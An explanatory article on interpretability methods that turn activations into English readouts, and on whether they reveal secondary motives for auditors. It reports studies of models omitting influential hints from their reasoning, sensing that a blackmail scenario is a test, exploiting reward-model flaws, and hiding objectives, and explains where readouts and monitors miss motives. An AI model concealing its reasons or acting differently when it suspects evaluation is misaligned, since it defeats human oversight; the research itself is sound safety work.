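# Whether natural-language readouts of a model's activations reveal its secondary motives

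## What it means for a model to have more than one motive

Large language models such as Claude and GPT compute every word they write from long lists of numbers called activations, which nobody can read directly. In the past few years, researchers have built several methods for translating activations into English. Auditors, who check models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, use these translations to find out why a model produced a given output. Researchers don't yet know how fully the translations capture a model's reasons. This matters most when an output has several reasons, because a translation may include only the strongest.

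Suppose a user tells a model that he works in language technology research and thinks private firms have too much influence over it, then asks whether they do. The model says yes. It might have agreed with anyone, since the claim is plausible, or it might have agreed because this user believes it. Quite possibly both reasons played a part. The answer reads the same either way. Sood points out in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* that a model persuaded by a user and a model that already held the view produce indistinguishable text.

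### Activations and motives

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers that each perform a calculation and pass on the result. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The activations that matter here belong mostly to the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as a test case. Each residual-stream activation in that model has about four thousand entries, and its 32 layers produce some 3,200 of these activations for a prompt of a hundred tokens. A consideration like "the user thinks so" is more likely to be a pattern across many entries than to have an entry of its own, and the pattern is probably clear at some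 layers and tokens and faint or absent at others.

A motive is a consideration represented inside the model that changes how likely the model is to produce an output. The term does not imply that the model feels anything or is conscious. The dominant motive is the consideration with the largest effect on an output, and a secondary motive is any other consideration that affects it. In the example, the plausibility of the claim might be dominant and the user's opinion secondary, or the other way round.

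It is easy to run together three different facts about a consideration:

- The model represents it: the activations carry the information.
- It influenced the output: it made that output more or less likely.
- The output would have differed without it.

A model can represent a great deal that has no influence on what it writes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) demonstrated this using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. It removed the property from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions changed. A probe could read a property very well even when the model did not use it for its predictions. So finding the user's opinion in an activation is weak evidence on its own about why the model agreed, because we would expect the model to represent an opinion stated in the prompt.

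Li and colleagues separate similar questions in their experiments. They ask what a pattern in the activations stands for, whether changing an activation changes the output, and whether deleting part of the prompt changes the output. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

### Influence without a difference

That a consideration can influence an answer which would have been the same without it takes a little arithmetic to see. The numbers below are an illustration and come from no real model. Suppose that each consideration pushes the model towards agreeing (a positive number) or away from it (a negative one), that the pushes add up to a total $s$, and that the probability of agreeing is

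$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

A total of zero gives a 50% probability of agreeing. Suppose also that the model always gives the more probable answer. The claim's plausibility adds 2.0 to the total, the user's opinion adds 0.8, and contrary evidence subtracts 1.5. The total is 1.3, which gives a 79% probability of agreeing. Without the user's opinion, the total falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, so the model still agrees. The table compares this case with two variations.

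| Plausibility | User's opinion | Contrary evidence | Probability of agreeing | Without the user's opinion | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +0.8 | -1.5 | 79% | 62% | No |
| +2.0 | +0.8 | -2.5 | 57% | 38% | Yes |
| +2.0 | +2.0 | -1.5 | 92% | 62% | No |

The user's opinion adds +0.8 in both rows. The only difference is that the contrary evidence is weaker in the second row, so there the opinion decides the answer. Whether a secondary motive is decisive therefore depends on the strength of the other considerations. This is one reason for auditors to care about small motives, since a preference that never changes the answer in a hundred easy test questions may change it on the first close call.

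In the third row the two supporting considerations are equally strong, so neither is dominant. Removing either one lowers the probability but doesn't change the answer. Removing both lowers the probability to 18%, and the model disagrees. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because either cause is enough without the other. An experimenter who removes one thing at a time will systematically miss causes that have a backup. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interpretability research inherited this problem from the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation, in which a cause is, roughly, something without which the effect would not have happened.

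The problem is worse than in the third row if the model uses only the stronger of the two supporting pushes. Removing either +2.0 would then leave even the probability unchanged, at 62%. Read strictly, the definition would count neither consideration as a motive, which is absurd, since removing both reverses the answer. It is more sensible to count a consideration as a motive if it makes a difference once its backup is removed.

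Adding a consideration can reveal an effect that removing it does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that removing information from an activation tests whether it matters to the model's behaviour, while patching it in tests whether it is sufficient. In the third row, if we start with only the contrary evidence and add either of the two +2.0 pushes, the model switches from disagreeing to agreeing.

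Which motive counts as dominant and which as secondary can depend on the scale used to measure them. In the first row, the contrary evidence gives a clearly larger push (1.5) than the user's opinion (0.8), but each changes the probability by roughly 16 percentage points because the curve flattens as it nears 100%.

In real models, motives also don't simply add together. The user's opinion might make the claim look more plausible, and so affect the answer through the other motive rather than separately from it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also warns about such chains. The opinion can alter how the model represents the claim, and that representation can alter the answer, yet the answer may not depend on the opinion.

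Sood measured the third kind of fact directly, with questions like the one about private firms. Two open models answered each question twice, once on its own and once preceded by a user's short biography and opinion. Sood counted a model as moved only if its answer changed towards the opinion. Each model moved on 47% of trials. That figure is a poor guide to other questions, because the question set has only 32 distinct claims, and on a broader set of survey questions a similar stated preference moved one model on 19% of trials and the other on 7%. The measure is clean, but it captures only cases like the second row. It misses cases like the first and third rows, where the opinion raised the probability of an answer that the model was going to give anyway.

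### Why auditors stopped relying on the model's own account

A simple way to learn a model's motives is to read what it writes about them. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Several experiments have used hints to test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

According to Sood's summary, Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), biased multiple-choice questions either by always putting the correct answer in the same position or by telling the model which answer the user believed was right. Both methods changed the models' answers, but the models left the bias out of their written reasoning and justified the biased answer on other grounds. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), extended the test to models trained to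 reason at length and found that these too could omit a hint on which their answer depended. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from this line of work in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but still gave the hinted answer.

The result is easy to reproduce. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran three small models on three sets of reasoning questions. The hint appeared as a Stanford professor's opinion, as a tag in the question's metadata, or as black squares marking an option. They kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and the reasoning never mentioned the hint in at least 80% of those.

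They argue that people have read too much into such numbers. Written reasoning compresses a computation spread over a whole network into a few sentences, so it can be incomplete without being false. They tested this by sampling the reasoning repeatedly, since a hint left out of one attempt for brevity may appear in another. In one model, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts mentioned the professor's opinion came close to 90%, but in the other two it stayed below 50%. For metadata and black squares, extra attempts hardly helped. The defence therefore covers only some hints and some models. It is also of limited help to an auditor who has one piece of reasoning to read and cannot see an omitted motive, whatever the reason for the omission.

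The experimenters selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer, so all the hints in these experiments belong in the second row of the table. If written reasoning omits considerations that decide the outcome, there is little reason to expect it to include those that influence the outcome without deciding it.

Asking the model directly does no better. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer. Before any special training, the model predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had built the set so that the answer changed in about half.

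The problem persists in newer models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added signs of what the user would like to hear. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. Some stated the preference outright, while others, such as emails or browser history, left the model to infer it. The researchers counted answers that took the user's preferred side when the reasoning recorded no decision to do so. They included answers whose reasoning only mentioned the preference, which is a stricter standard than the earlier hint experiments used and a better one for finding motives. All 15 models gave such answers more often when the preference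 came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Some of the answers that silently followed the user's preference may have matched it by coincidence. Every question appeared with each of the two sides as the preferred one, so a model that picked a side and ignored the user would match the preference about half the time. The experimenters dropped cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. In a separate test that does not depend on the count of silent answers, they had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge from the conversation whether an answer had been fitted to the user. With the written reasoning in view, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect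 separation. Seeing the reasoning added at most 0.02 to that score. A weaker judge gained slightly more from it.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) takes this statement as evidence that monitorability is weakening more widely. According to OpenAI, Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

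Activations look attractive by comparison because a model computes its output from them. Anything in the prompt that influenced the output must have passed through them, whether or not the model wrote about it. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show what auditors hope to gain. In one simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle intends to switch it off, and it finds out about his extramarital affair. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the model declined to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons, and wrote nothing about the situation being a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that Anthropic applied to such cases. It includes a verbaliser, a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it. The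 text, or readout, for the blackmail scenario included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar signs of suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions where the model never voiced any suspicion. In real conversations the figure was below 1%.

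That gives the refusal two candidate motives, an ethical objection and a suspicion that the scene was staged. If the readout is accurate, the model represented the suspicion, but we still don't know whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal, or whether Claude would have blackmailed Kyle without it. Work on other models by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also described by The Decoder, gives some reason to think such a suspicion can affect behaviour. Covert misbehaviour became more frequent when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less frequent when they added them. Those were different models in different situations, so the results can't settle why Claude refused.

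### From the activation to the auditor

Davies and Bearman treat the monitoring of written reasoning as a chain of conditions, in which the first unmet condition shows where monitoring first failed. Reading motives from activations also depends on a chain of conditions, which the example of the user who thinks private firms have too much influence can illustrate.

For an auditor to learn from a readout that the user's opinion helped produce the model's agreement, the opinion must be present in the particular activation that the method reads, out of the thousands that the prompt produced, and in a form that a sentence can express. The verbaliser must also mention it, which depends on what its training rewarded. The readout may devote less space to an opinion that contributes +0.8 than to a plausible claim that contributes +2.0, or than to the topic of the conversation, which pushes in no direction.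 If the opinion does appear, something must still identify it as a cause of the agreement, since a readout can mention a user's view simply because the user stated it. Finally, the auditor must be able to tell the report from an invention. Verbalisers write things that are false, and a readout that names the user's opinion is weak evidence if the same verbaliser would have named one for a user who had expressed none.

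## How activations are turned into text

Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and every layer then works on lists of the same length. A researcher can therefore replace one of these lists with an activation saved from another run, and the model will still write text as usual. Methods for turning activations into sentences all rely on this. They differ in how much training the model gets before it describes an activation and in what that training rewards.

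### Patching an activation into another prompt

The simplest approach uses no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run a model on some text and save one activation. They then give the model a second prompt, which invites a description and contains a placeholder such as "x". At a chosen layer of this second run, they replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one. The remaining layers run normally and the model generates a continuation, which is the readout. The second prompt contains none of the original text, so the saved activation is the readout's only source of information about that text.

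The wording of the second prompt determines the kind of readout. To get descriptions of people and things, the researchers gave it a few examples in the form "subject: description" and put the placeholder where the next subject would go. They tried this on Vicuna 13B, an open model, with activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With activations from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. Layer 4 gave a title held by queens, layer 5 gave the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and layer 6 gave Diana herself, with the years of her birth and death. The last token alone refers only to Wales, but over six layers its activation takes in more and more of the words before it. A readout thus describes one token at one layer, and the next layer may give a different description.

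Patching worked surprisingly well for simple facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared it with linear probes on twelve tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive from the activation for the company's name. On that task, patching was right 48% of the time and the probe 5%. Patching did significantly better than the probe on six tasks and worse on one. But the comparison favored patching. A patching result counted as correct if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of the layer to patch into, while the probe was scored on a single answer. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training a probe.

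The layers after the patch can also add information of their own. The dates in the description of Diana, for instance, might not be in the saved activation. The activation may only identify her, and the later layers may add the dates from what the model learned in training. This problem affects every method that uses a language model to read activations.

A model that hasn't been trained to read activations has also never encountered a mid-layer activation in place of an ordinary word. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tested patching with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small recent model. It averaged the activations over a scientific document and inserted the average into a prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. A prompt that began like the introduction to an abstract worked better, but 100 of 500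 readouts collapsed into repetition. An average over a whole document is probably harder to read than a single activation, so these results may understate how well patching can work. Still, someone looking for a faint secondary motive would want a more reliable method.

### Training a model to answer questions

In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed training a model to read activations by answering questions about them. They needed activations whose contents they already knew something about, so they controlled the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a commercial language model writes an instruction for the target model, such as a personality to adopt, together with questions and answers about it. The researchers run the target model with the instruction and save its activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer.

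They fine-tune a language model on these examples, which means training an existing model further on new data. The model receives the activation $h$ and the question, and training lowers

$$-\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question},\, h).$$

Training rewards the verbaliser for giving a high probability to the answer in the dataset. That answer comes from a model that was given the target's instruction, and nobody checks it against the activation. If the target was instructed to talk like a pirate, "like a pirate" counts as correct whether or not this activation carries that information. The verbaliser may therefore learn to guess when the activation contains little relevant information.

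Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training. An activation oracle is a verbaliser that should be able to answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in its training. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and the question. With three activations from layer 18 of a model that has just read a film review, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At the oracle's own layer 1, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the running state $h_i$ of its placeholder:

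$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales the saved activation to the length of the state it is added to, so activations from different layers have a similar strength. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's state with the activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at layer 1, the activations grew by a factor of 100,000 during training.

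They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about instructions (64,000 examples).** These come from Pan and colleagues' dataset. A typical question asks about the assistant's tone.
- **Classification (336,000 examples).** The researchers turned seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true or which tense a verb is in.
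- **Context prediction (600,000 examples).** The oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to produce the words that came just before or after it.

Context prediction needs no human labels and no second model to write answers, because the text supplies them. It can therefore use any collection of writing, which exposes the oracle to activations from text on almost any subject. The other two tasks teach the oracle to answer the question in the prompt.

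Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on progressively more tasks, and the full mixture scored best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. More tasks also meant more examples, so they ran a second comparison on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. Replacing part of the question-answering data with context prediction improved most of the scores, and increasing the total to a million examples improved them again. Variety and quantity therefore both seem to matter, although the researchers separated the two on only one model.

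The gain was not universal. One test used models fine-tuned on the biographies of invented people. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the oracle had to answer questions such as what that person's favourite food was. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference. The test is useful because the answers appear nowhere in the prompt, so an oracle can't pass by reconstructing the prompt. The results also show that oracles often fail when the information isn't in the text. Some of these failures may come from the fine-tuned models, which themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

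An oracle normally outputs a short answer to the question. None of its training examples has a verified motive as the answer, so to identify a motive correctly it has to generalise from tones, tenses and neighbouring words to the reasons for a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a core limitation of supervised training, which can only use cases where researchers can determine what an activation contains.

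### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the need for known answers. An NLA pairs a verbaliser, which describes an activation in text, with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Nobody can check the description directly, but comparing the rebuilt activation with the original tests whether the description contains enough information to rebuild it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits the idea to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and, independently, to Chalnev.

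Both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one special token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a large constant in their open models, and suspect that the early layers distort a large vector less before it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbaliser then writes its readout one token at a time.

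The reconstructor receives only the readout, wrapped in a short prompt of its own. It keeps the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, which in most of the Claude NLAs is about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its activation at the last token is the state of a model that has just read a description. A final step, a learned matrix multiplication and a learned shift, converts this into the state of a model reading the original text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains why this step is necessary.

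#### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Write $h$ for an activation, $z$ for a readout that the verbaliser $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ for the reconstructor's version of the activation. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 \right].$$

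One of the two expectations is an average over activations from a large collection of text, and the other is over the readouts that the verbaliser might write for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1.

A squared distance means little by itself, so they report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. It compares the loss with the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation $\bar h$:

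$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h} \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose that always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15. The FVE is then $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. FVE adds up errors over all the entries of a vector, so the readout can leave out a consideration that accounts for very little of the variation between activations, and the omission barely lowers the score. An FVE of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that the readout contains 70% of what the model was thinking.

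#### The warm start

This training can't start from two unmodified copies of the target, because the verbaliser has never processed a mid-layer activation in place of an embedding and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on examples. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each text up to the cut. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at the last token before the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

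For each summary, Claude is instructed to imagine a language model that has to predict the next words, and to list the four or five features most important for the prediction, starting with the most important. The last feature must describe the very end of the text. Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so the summaries are informed guesses about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions steer Claude's answers and introduce unknown biases. To limit these biases, they use mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant, where Claude might speculate about the assistant's state of mind.

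About 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembles the web pages and books on which models first train, but auditors mostly apply the finished NLAs to conversations and coding sessions. The training data for the open-model NLAs was more balanced, with conversations making up half of the activations in the main phase of training.

#### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

After the warm start, the two components train together on the loss, without the summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It receives a readout, and each update adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the original activation.

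The verbaliser needs a different method because its output consists of discrete words, and a word can't be adjusted by a small amount to reduce the error. It learns by trial and error, which is known as reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several readouts, and each gets the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The update makes readouts with above-average rewards for that activation more likely and the others less likely. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated this training on Qwen3-8B, with eight readouts for each of 256 activations in every update. The verbaliser generated about a million readouts over 500 updates.

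Nothing in this reward requires readable English. The two components could in principle settle on a private code, and in early experiments without the warm start, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start makes this less likely by starting from fluent summaries, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from them. With $V_0$ for the verbaliser as it was after the warm start, training maximises

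$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(h,z) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( V \,\Vert\, V_0 \right).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbaliser's probabilities for the next word have moved from their starting values. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty, and Bazzani and Mossing use 0.01. The penalty keeps the text readable only because the text was readable at the start, and it does not measure truth or clarity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that writing quality declined steadily over training. They tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the readouts, reordering their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information the reconstructor uses seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

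During this phase, FVE rises from 0.3–0.4, its level after the warm start, to 0.6–0.8. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as many steps as the one before. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors, or about 580 H100-hours. By comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the smaller Qwen3-8B in 10 H100-hours and one for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in 90 hours on the newer H200.

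### Reading a readout

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the activation at the line break that follows. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The table compares the opening of each of the readout's five snippets with the text, and in some cases includes a detail from later in the snippet.

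| From the readout | Comparison with the text |
|---|---|
| "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" | Roughly right. It is a comic verse, though not a limerick. |
| "Informal, playful poetry collection format", with the header "Foolish poetry!" | The prompt has no such header. |
| "Fragmentary amateur content with varied topics", including "Wearing my white jacket" | The prompt has no jacket and only one topic. |
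| "Recognizable joke template", with the possible ending "A hopping, hungry rabbit" | The prompt has no rabbit, but Claude's next line ends with one. |
| The final token is "rabbit", and "That silly habit" may follow | Wrong about the final token, which is a line break after "grab it,". Both words rhyme with "grab it". |

The individual sentences in this readout describe the prompt poorly, and several of the quotations in them don't appear in the prompt. But all five snippets mention a rabbit, which the prompt never does. The rabbit is the part worth an auditor's attention, because it can't have been copied from the prompt and it matches what Claude then wrote.

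Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving little weight to single details. They trust a claim more when it also appears in the readouts for neighbouring tokens, and they found that such recurring claims are more often true. This advice works well for a planned rhyme, which one would expect to dominate the activation at the end of a line. It works less well for finding a secondary motive, because a faint consideration might appear in only one snippet at one token, and a reader who follows the advice would discount it.

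The readout's layout also comes from the warm start. The snippets cover genre, format and likely continuations because the summaries did, and the last snippet covers the end of the text because the instructions to Claude required it. An auditor who wants to know why a model agreed with a user has to extract the answer from snippets designed to describe what might come next.

### Asked and unasked readouts

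An oracle answers a question about an activation, whereas an NLA describes the activation without being given a question. In the example of the user with a view on private firms, suppose an auditor suspects that the model agreed in order to please the user. The auditor can ask an oracle what the user believes, or whether the assistant is trying to agree with him. The question directs the oracle to that consideration even if it is a small part of the activation. With an NLA, the auditor reads the snippets and hopes one mentions the user's opinion.

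But the auditor has to suspect something first. Anthropic's summary of the work on activation oracles lists among their limitations that they won't answer questions nobody thinks to ask. This matters in practice because auditors often start with strange behaviour and only a vague idea of its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The NLA readouts for one such prompt referred to Russian well before Claude's reply began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data for prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they found some. They find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same idea.

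They also argue that a detail that appears without prompting is better evidence than an answer to a question. If an auditor asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle's answer could be a plausible guess based on the question. An NLA isn't given a question to guess from. The argument seems right, but it favours NLAs only when they mention the motive, and the auditor can't ask them for more detail.

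The two kinds of method overlap somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues sometimes asked their oracle the open-ended question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", which suggests no particular motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalisers into oracles by fine-tuning them on Pan and colleagues' questions. These oracles did better than a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 trained only on the questions. But more NLA training beforehand did not reliably help, and first training a model to reproduce the preceding text often worked as well and took less compute.

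A sensible auditor would probably use both methods, reading NLA descriptions to form suspicions and then asking an oracle about each one. Their results would not be independent evidence if both methods were applied to the same activation, since neither can recover information that the activation lacks.

### Whether the model is explaining itself

Anthropic introduced NLAs as a way to train Claude to explain its own activations. The verbaliser does come from Claude, but the phrase is misleading if it suggests that Claude is reporting on itself. Patching comes closest to literal self-explanation, because the same model with the same weights can both produce the activation and describe it. Using the same model isn't essential, though. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generally got better descriptions when they patched activations from a smaller Vicuna model into a larger one.

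The open-model oracles differ from their target models only by an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained the adapter and left the original weights unchanged. With the adapter switched off, the oracle is the target model again, and they used it in that state to produce the activations for training. An NLA verbaliser differs more from its target model. The page for one released verbaliser, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, warns that training has repurposed the model entirely and that it is no longer useful as a general language model.

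Starting from a copy of the target model helps because the copy's layers already work with activations of the right kind. Karvonen and colleagues also cite the finding by Li and colleagues that models explain their own computations better than other models do. The further training helps too, because a target model trained to deny some aim might deny it when asked, whereas the verbaliser's reward depends on rebuilding the activation and not on keeping the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly where the target would not, though the training doesn't guarantee that it will mention every secret.

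A copy also contains information the target learned in training. For one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from a model they knew had a concealed objective, and the NLA's training text contained nothing about that objective. If a readout mentions the objective, the words may come partly from information already in the verbaliser. Anthropic gives a milder example for oracles. A model may pick up several clues about a user without inferring that he is Irish, and an oracle trained to identify users might make that inference itself.

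*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained for one model to lightly fine-tuned versions of it and lost little FVE. This is convenient for auditors, who would otherwise need a new NLA for every version. But the small loss is weak evidence that the NLA would detect a motive introduced by the fine-tuning, because FVE is averaged over all activations and a small change in the model's aims might hardly affect it.

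Šekrst and Geld worry about how people will interpret readouts outside the laboratory. A regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts may treat a readout as the model's own account of its thinking, and may conclude that the model has no suspicious motive if the readout doesn't mention one. It is safer to treat a readout as the output of a second model that has the same origins as the target but was trained differently.

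### The cost of reading every token

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. Reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would therefore require generating about five million tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard as roughly the practical limit. Many transcripts in real audits are longer than 10,000 tokens. The amount of text required also rules out reading every token while a model is training, when new motives might first appear. Bazzani and Mossing capped their readouts at 150 tokens, which would reduce the total for the same conversation to at most 1.5 million, but a shorter readout presumably has less room for minor considerations.

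Oracles use less computation per question because their answers are short and one prompt can hold many activations. Anthropic notes that answering a single question still takes more computation than producing the activation did, and testing each new suspicion requires another question. A linear probe adds almost no computation to running the target model, but detecting each new property requires a new probe.

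In practice, auditors read the readouts from only a sample of tokens. To measure how often Claude suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 readouts mentioned a suspicion. In the blackmail scenario, this method found suspicion less often than reading what Claude wrote. Claude's written remarks about being tested took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, so the sample usually missed them.

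Suppose a motive would show up in the readouts for 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, and an auditor checks the readouts for 50 tokens chosen at random. Each token has a 0.5% chance of being one of the 20, so the chance of missing all 20 is about $0.995^{50}$, or 78%. Even with a perfect verbaliser, the auditor would fail to see the motive in most such transcripts.

One way to improve the readouts is to choose which tokens to read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ranks token positions by signals such as how the model distributes its attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. Several of these signals favor much the same positions, which suggests that the ranking is stable. However, a token that is informative about the text in general may not reveal a minor motive.

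Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over a window of neighbouring tokens and produced one readout per window. With windows of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token conversation needs 157 readouts instead of 10,000. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. In models trained to keep a secret word, the word showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and wider windows made it steadily harder to recover. In another test, a model invented a record because the tool for looking it up was broken. The activations carried signs of this throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window grew longer than the passage.

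## Where a motive is represented and whether it can be put into words

An ordinary readout describes the activation at one layer and one token. That activation can contain some information from much of the prompt, but a model carries forward only some of what it computes. If the user's opinion about private firms isn't in the activation that the auditor picked, even a perfect verbaliser can't report it.

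### Which layer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied NLA readouts from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. NLAs that read a layer just before the model's midpoint produced readouts that referred to this aim. Readouts from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases that the model had learned to exploit, but never connected them to reward models. An auditor with only the later readouts would know about several odd behaviours but would have to guess the reason for them.

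Previous work on the same model guided the choice of the earlier layer. It had found a feature for reward-model bias there and none at later layers, which suggests that the later readouts miss the aim because it is faint or absent in those activations, not because the verbaliser fails to describe it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier findings to show which layer to read. Most of the Claude NLAs read the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so the usual setup would have missed this motive.

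The rhyming couplet about the carrot also suggests that the layer matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the readout to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, turned the edited text back into an activation, and replaced the original activation with it. In Claude Opus 4.6, at the usual layer, the rhyme did not change. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had found that the model plans rhymes, and the model consistently wrote "mouse". The models also differ, so the layer may not be the whole explanation.

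Bazzani and Mossing tested layers more directly. They trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, again about two-thirds of the way through, and gave it activations from other layers of models trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the secret appeared in the readouts more reliably when the activation came from an early layer, even though the NLA had not been trained on early layers. They also added a vector for a concept to the running state at layer 12. The concept appeared in the readouts more often when the activation came from layer 12 or 18 than when it came from layer 24. An artificial vector may fade faster than a consideration the model arrived at by itself, so this second result is weaker evidence about motives than the first.

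One remedy is to give the verbaliser several layers at once, as Bazzani and Mossing did with a multilayer NLA whose verbaliser receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at the same token. It recovered the six secret words and the injected concepts more often than the ordinary NLA, and did about as well or better on their other tests. They note that the gain on injected concepts is unsurprising, since the verbaliser now receives activations from the layer where the injection happened.

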